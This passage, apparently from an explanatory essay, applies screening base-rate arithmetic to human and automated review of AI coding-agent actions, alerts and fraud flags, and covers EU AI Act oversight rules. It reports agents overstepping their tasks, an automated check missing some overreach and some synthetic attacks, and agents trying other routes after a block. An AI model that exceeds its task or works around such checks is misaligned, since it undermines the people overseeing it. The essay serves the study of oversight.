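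The specialists gave their second opinions without knowing that an AI had disagreed with a colleague or that their own label would decide the case, so their independence was artificial. Simulations of AI in breast screening had the same limitation, and real arbiters in AIMS then dismissed most of the extra cancers the AI had flagged. The lead researcher of the second-opinion study works for VUNO, which makes the AI used in that study.

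### Bags with planted weapons

Airport screeners look at every bag, so they resemble first readers more than arbiters. They easily meet the high-volume condition. Airports also test them regularly with planted images of forbidden items. Real weapons are so rare that these images probably make up most of the threats a screener sees. The airport can therefore influence the base rate its staff adapt to.

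Screeners who score well on planted images may still miss real weapons. In the airport research on time limits, even screeners working fast detected 87% of test items after half an hour. But Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite an undercover operation in which screeners missed over 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives.

The two results come from different tests, so the gap between them has no single explanation. One difference is that the airport's software draws on a fixed set of images, whereas an undercover team, like a smuggler, chooses what to send through. This matters less for a breast-screening programme that mixes images of past cancers into its readers' workload, because tumours will look much the same from one year to the next.

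### Alerts on the ward

Hospital software warns staff about risky prescriptions and about patients who may be getting worse. A prescription warning usually goes to the person who just wrote the prescription, much as the German mammography prompts went to the radiologist who had just called the image normal.

Hospitals can count how many alerts staff override and ask experts how many of the overrides were appropriate, but neither figure measures how well staff recognise the alerts that need action. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 alerts need action, in line with the estimate that 10–20% of hospital alarms do, and that staff act on 100 and override 900. If all 100 needed action, staff would have acted on 67% of the 150, and 94% of their overrides would be appropriate. If staff picked the 100 at random, they would act on about 10% of the 150, but 85% of their overrides would still be appropriate.

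It is also harder to tell whether an alert was correct than it is in breast screening. When a nurse responds to an alert and the patient recovers, nobody can be sure the patient would otherwise have deteriorated.

### Approving what an AI agent does

Coding agents are AI systems that write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Many ask for permission before they act, which makes the developer a final reviewer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier, undated post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

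A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. In Aberdeen, the panel cleared 96% of the women the AI had flagged, and many of those decisions seem to have been sound. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, which is more informative because it shows that they do push back on some requests. But developers can reject a plan as a matter of taste, even if it isn't dangerous.

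Anthropic also tested people directly. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. The company then gave the same commands to its automated check. The table below is derived from the published counts.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
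|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check caught 89%. If either could have blocked a command, the two together would have stopped only six more commands than the check alone. The testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that the check blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that the check missed were also harder for people to spot, as was the case with cancers.

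The testers' performance also fell much faster than in breast screening. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, whereas English mammogram readers showed no clear loss of sensitivity over 200 cases. Some of the fall may be due to who reached 50 requests, since people who click quickly get there sooner. Anthropic does not report whether refusals also declined among sessions of similar length.

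The testers had no project of their own to protect, and Anthropic was promoting the automated check. People working on their own code might do better, but even if they caught three times as many as the testers did, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's subscription plans have used the automated check by default. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks for manual approval again. A person who used to see every command may now see only a few, and software selects most of those.

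This changes the base rate greatly. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Taken at face value, these figures give a block a likelihood ratio of 0.83/0.004, or about 200, compared with 9.4 for the AI flag in the earlier mammography illustration. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, 17% of blocked actions would be dangerous. If one in 10,000 were, 2% would be.

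A reviewer who sees only blocked actions should therefore refuse much more readily than one who reviews every action. One experiment suggests that people may not make this adjustment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task.

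One group decided on every action. Of the requests it saw, 39% were out of scope, and it approved 40.3% of those. For another group, a model allowed eight actions and passed on the other ten, 70% of which were out of scope. That group approved 46.1% of the out-of-scope requests. The difference could be due to chance, but research on prevalence would predict a lower approval rate when out-of-scope requests are more common. Ten requests may have been too few for anyone to notice the higher share.

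The participants' idea of an error may also have differed from the study's definition. In the group that decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Yan therefore treats what the task authorised and what the user wants as separate standards. A third group set rules in advance for four types of action. They chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about.

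How closely developers check AI agents also depends on context. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants said their checking depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the consequences of the action and how much time they had. The researchers warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may reflect fatigue.

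Some of this flexibility is sensible, since a reviewer should need less suspicion to stop an irreversible action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of actions by agents using its public API were irreversible, although Anthropic's own model classified the actions and could have misjudged some. An organisation could reserve careful human review for irreversible actions.

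Experienced users already seem to supervise Claude Code differently from newer users. They let it run without any approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20%, but they interrupt it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5%. Anthropic sees this as a move from approving each step to monitoring the work. But people often interrupted to supply technical details or because the agent was slow, so the interruption rate does not measure how many dangerous actions they stopped.

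### When someone is trying not to be flagged

The base-rate calculations for mammography assume that the cancers an AI system misses do not change in response to it. Those cancers are hard to see, but installing the software does not make them harder to see. The assumption may not hold for fraud or banned material, because the people responsible can change what they do when they learn what gets flagged.

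Suppose a bank's AI checks 100,000 payments, 100 of them fraudulent. It flags 80 of the frauds and 1,000 legitimate payments. The fraudsters then adapt, and it flags only 40 of the frauds.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds in the review queue | 80 of 1,080 (7.4%) | 40 of 1,040 (3.8%) |
| Frauds among unflagged payments | 1 in 4,900 | 1 in 1,650 |

The reviewers now find fewer frauds, and the bank could easily conclude that fraud has fallen. If reviewers demand more evidence because fraud is now rarer among the cases they see, they will also miss more of the 40 frauds that still reach them. In breast screening, finding fewer cancers in the review queue may mean that cancer has become less common or that people are catching more of it earlier. When people are trying to evade detection, as in fraud, a similar fall may mean that they have shifted their activity to cases nobody reviews.

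Checks on unflagged cases therefore go out of date sooner at a bank than in a screening programme. A screening programme can reread a random sample of cleared mammograms and use the result until the software, the equipment or the population of women attending changes. A bank has to keep sampling because its opponents may have changed their methods since the last check. Good average performance is also less reassuring for a bank, since an opponent who finds a weakness will use it repeatedly.

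Tests with deliberate attacks are useful, but they don't measure how well a check handles ordinary cases. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried synthetic attacks on Claude Code's automated check. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate across the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The retest included attacks that Anthropic had never seen, which makes it less likely that the company had only fixed known examples. Anthropic notes that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic. The figure may overstate how often the check misses an agent's ordinary mistakes, but a determined attacker might get past the check more often than that.

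Checking an AI agent's actions differs from reviewing mammograms, even when nobody means harm. A mammogram stays the same after a reviewer clears it, but an agent tries something else after a refusal, so the check influences which actions come next.

### What carries over

Bayes' rule and the limit that unflagged cases place on sensitivity apply equally to mammograms, payments and computer commands. Any organisation can use this arithmetic, but it has to supply its own prevalence and error rates and measure them again when the software or the cases change.

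Claims about behaviour need more caution. People demand more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. This happens in laboratories, at airports and in medicine, so the tendency is probably general, although Yan's participants did not show the opposite shift when targets became common. Habitual approval of an agent's requests resembles habitual dismissal of false alarms. Readers in several studies also leaned towards an opinion they could see. A manager in another field could use these findings to decide what to test for, but not to predict the size of an effect, because the coding testers' steep decline over a session shows that such a prediction could be badly wrong.

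Other results depend on the mammograms. The AIMS arbiters dismissed so many early cancers partly because such tumours can be very hard to see. Reviewers in Aberdeen could check a flag against earlier images, but a person judging a new payment or command may have nothing comparable. The yield of the flags and the reading time saved also depend on how common breast cancer is, the AI's settings and how long a mammogram takes to read.

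### What EU law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, as amended to July 2026). Providers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

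Awareness of risks may not be enough to make reviewers careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. Knowing about incidents evidently did not make them careful, though it probably didn't cause the difference, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

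Specific information may work better than a general warning. In the Strasbourg mammography experiment, readers who had studied a summary of the AI's typical mistakes corrected more errors when they knew an opinion came from the AI. Article 14 also mentions only over-reliance, but the larger loss in AIMS came from arbiters dismissing correct flags. The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a provider could give them all the required powers without anyone measuring whether they use them well.

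The law goes further for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each reviewer wrongly confirmed 10% of false matches and they judged independently, both would confirm only 1%. If the second reviewer could see the first's decision and went along with it half the time, both would confirm at least 5%. English mammogram readers agreed with another reader's recall more often when they could see it, which is a good reason to keep the two reviews separate. The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

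As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The National Law Review includes medical devices in the second group, so the later date applies to high-risk mammography software. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the rule only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.
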